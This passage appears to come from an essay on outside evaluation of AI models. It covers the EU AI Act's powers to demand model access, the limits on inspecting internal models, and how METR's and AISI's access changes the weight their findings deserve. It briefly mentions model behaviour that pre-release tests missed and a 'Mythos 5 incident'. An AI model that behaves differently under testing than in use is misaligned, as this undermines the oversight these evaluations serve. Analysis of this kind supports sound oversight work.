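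European law can now require developers to let outsiders examine their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is obeying the rules, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The developer must then give them access, which can include the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

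But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's right to inspect a model that a company uses only internally is therefore much less certain, and outsiders know least about those models. Staff may also be less candid when access is compulsory than when the company has invited outsiders in. A company that faces a fine will probably have its lawyers check what its staff say, whereas METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about one report and get informal replies.

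### How access changes the case for light weight

Developers' better evidence is a much weaker reason to give outsiders little weight once an evaluator has tested the same model and read the same documents. METR found flaws in a survey that Anthropic had treated as its main evidence, and AISI found behaviour that the company's pre-release tests had missed. In the earlier illustrative calculation, access raised an outsider's weight on a model's present behaviour from 0.20 to 0.61. These cases don't confirm that figure, but they make it hard to defend a weight near zero. They may make evaluators look somewhat better than they are, because a review that finds a serious fault attracts more attention than one that finds nothing.

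Access helps much less with predicting catastrophes. AISI's results come from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence of how far the findings apply elsewhere. An evaluator also can't learn from a company's documents how governments would respond to a disaster, which the company doesn't know either.

Access can make evaluators less independent even if they stay honest, because they may start to make the developer's mistakes. Suppose an evaluator and a developer are each typically wrong by a factor of 3.2 in the odds. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to a factor of 2.3. If the evaluator works only from the developer's report, their errors might correlate at 0.8, and averaging would reduce the typical error only to a factor of 3.0. A review of a risk report is therefore worth less to a developer than a test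 the evaluator designed, even if the same person does both.

Few evaluators have this much access. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, studied four companies' internal models and investigated OpenAI's agents, and AISI is now sharing its records of the Mythos 5 incident with METR. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it will probably affect all of this work, so a developer should not count METR's reports as independent confirmations of one another. The developer would learn more by giving a second evaluator the same access and asking it to report before reading METR's conclusions.
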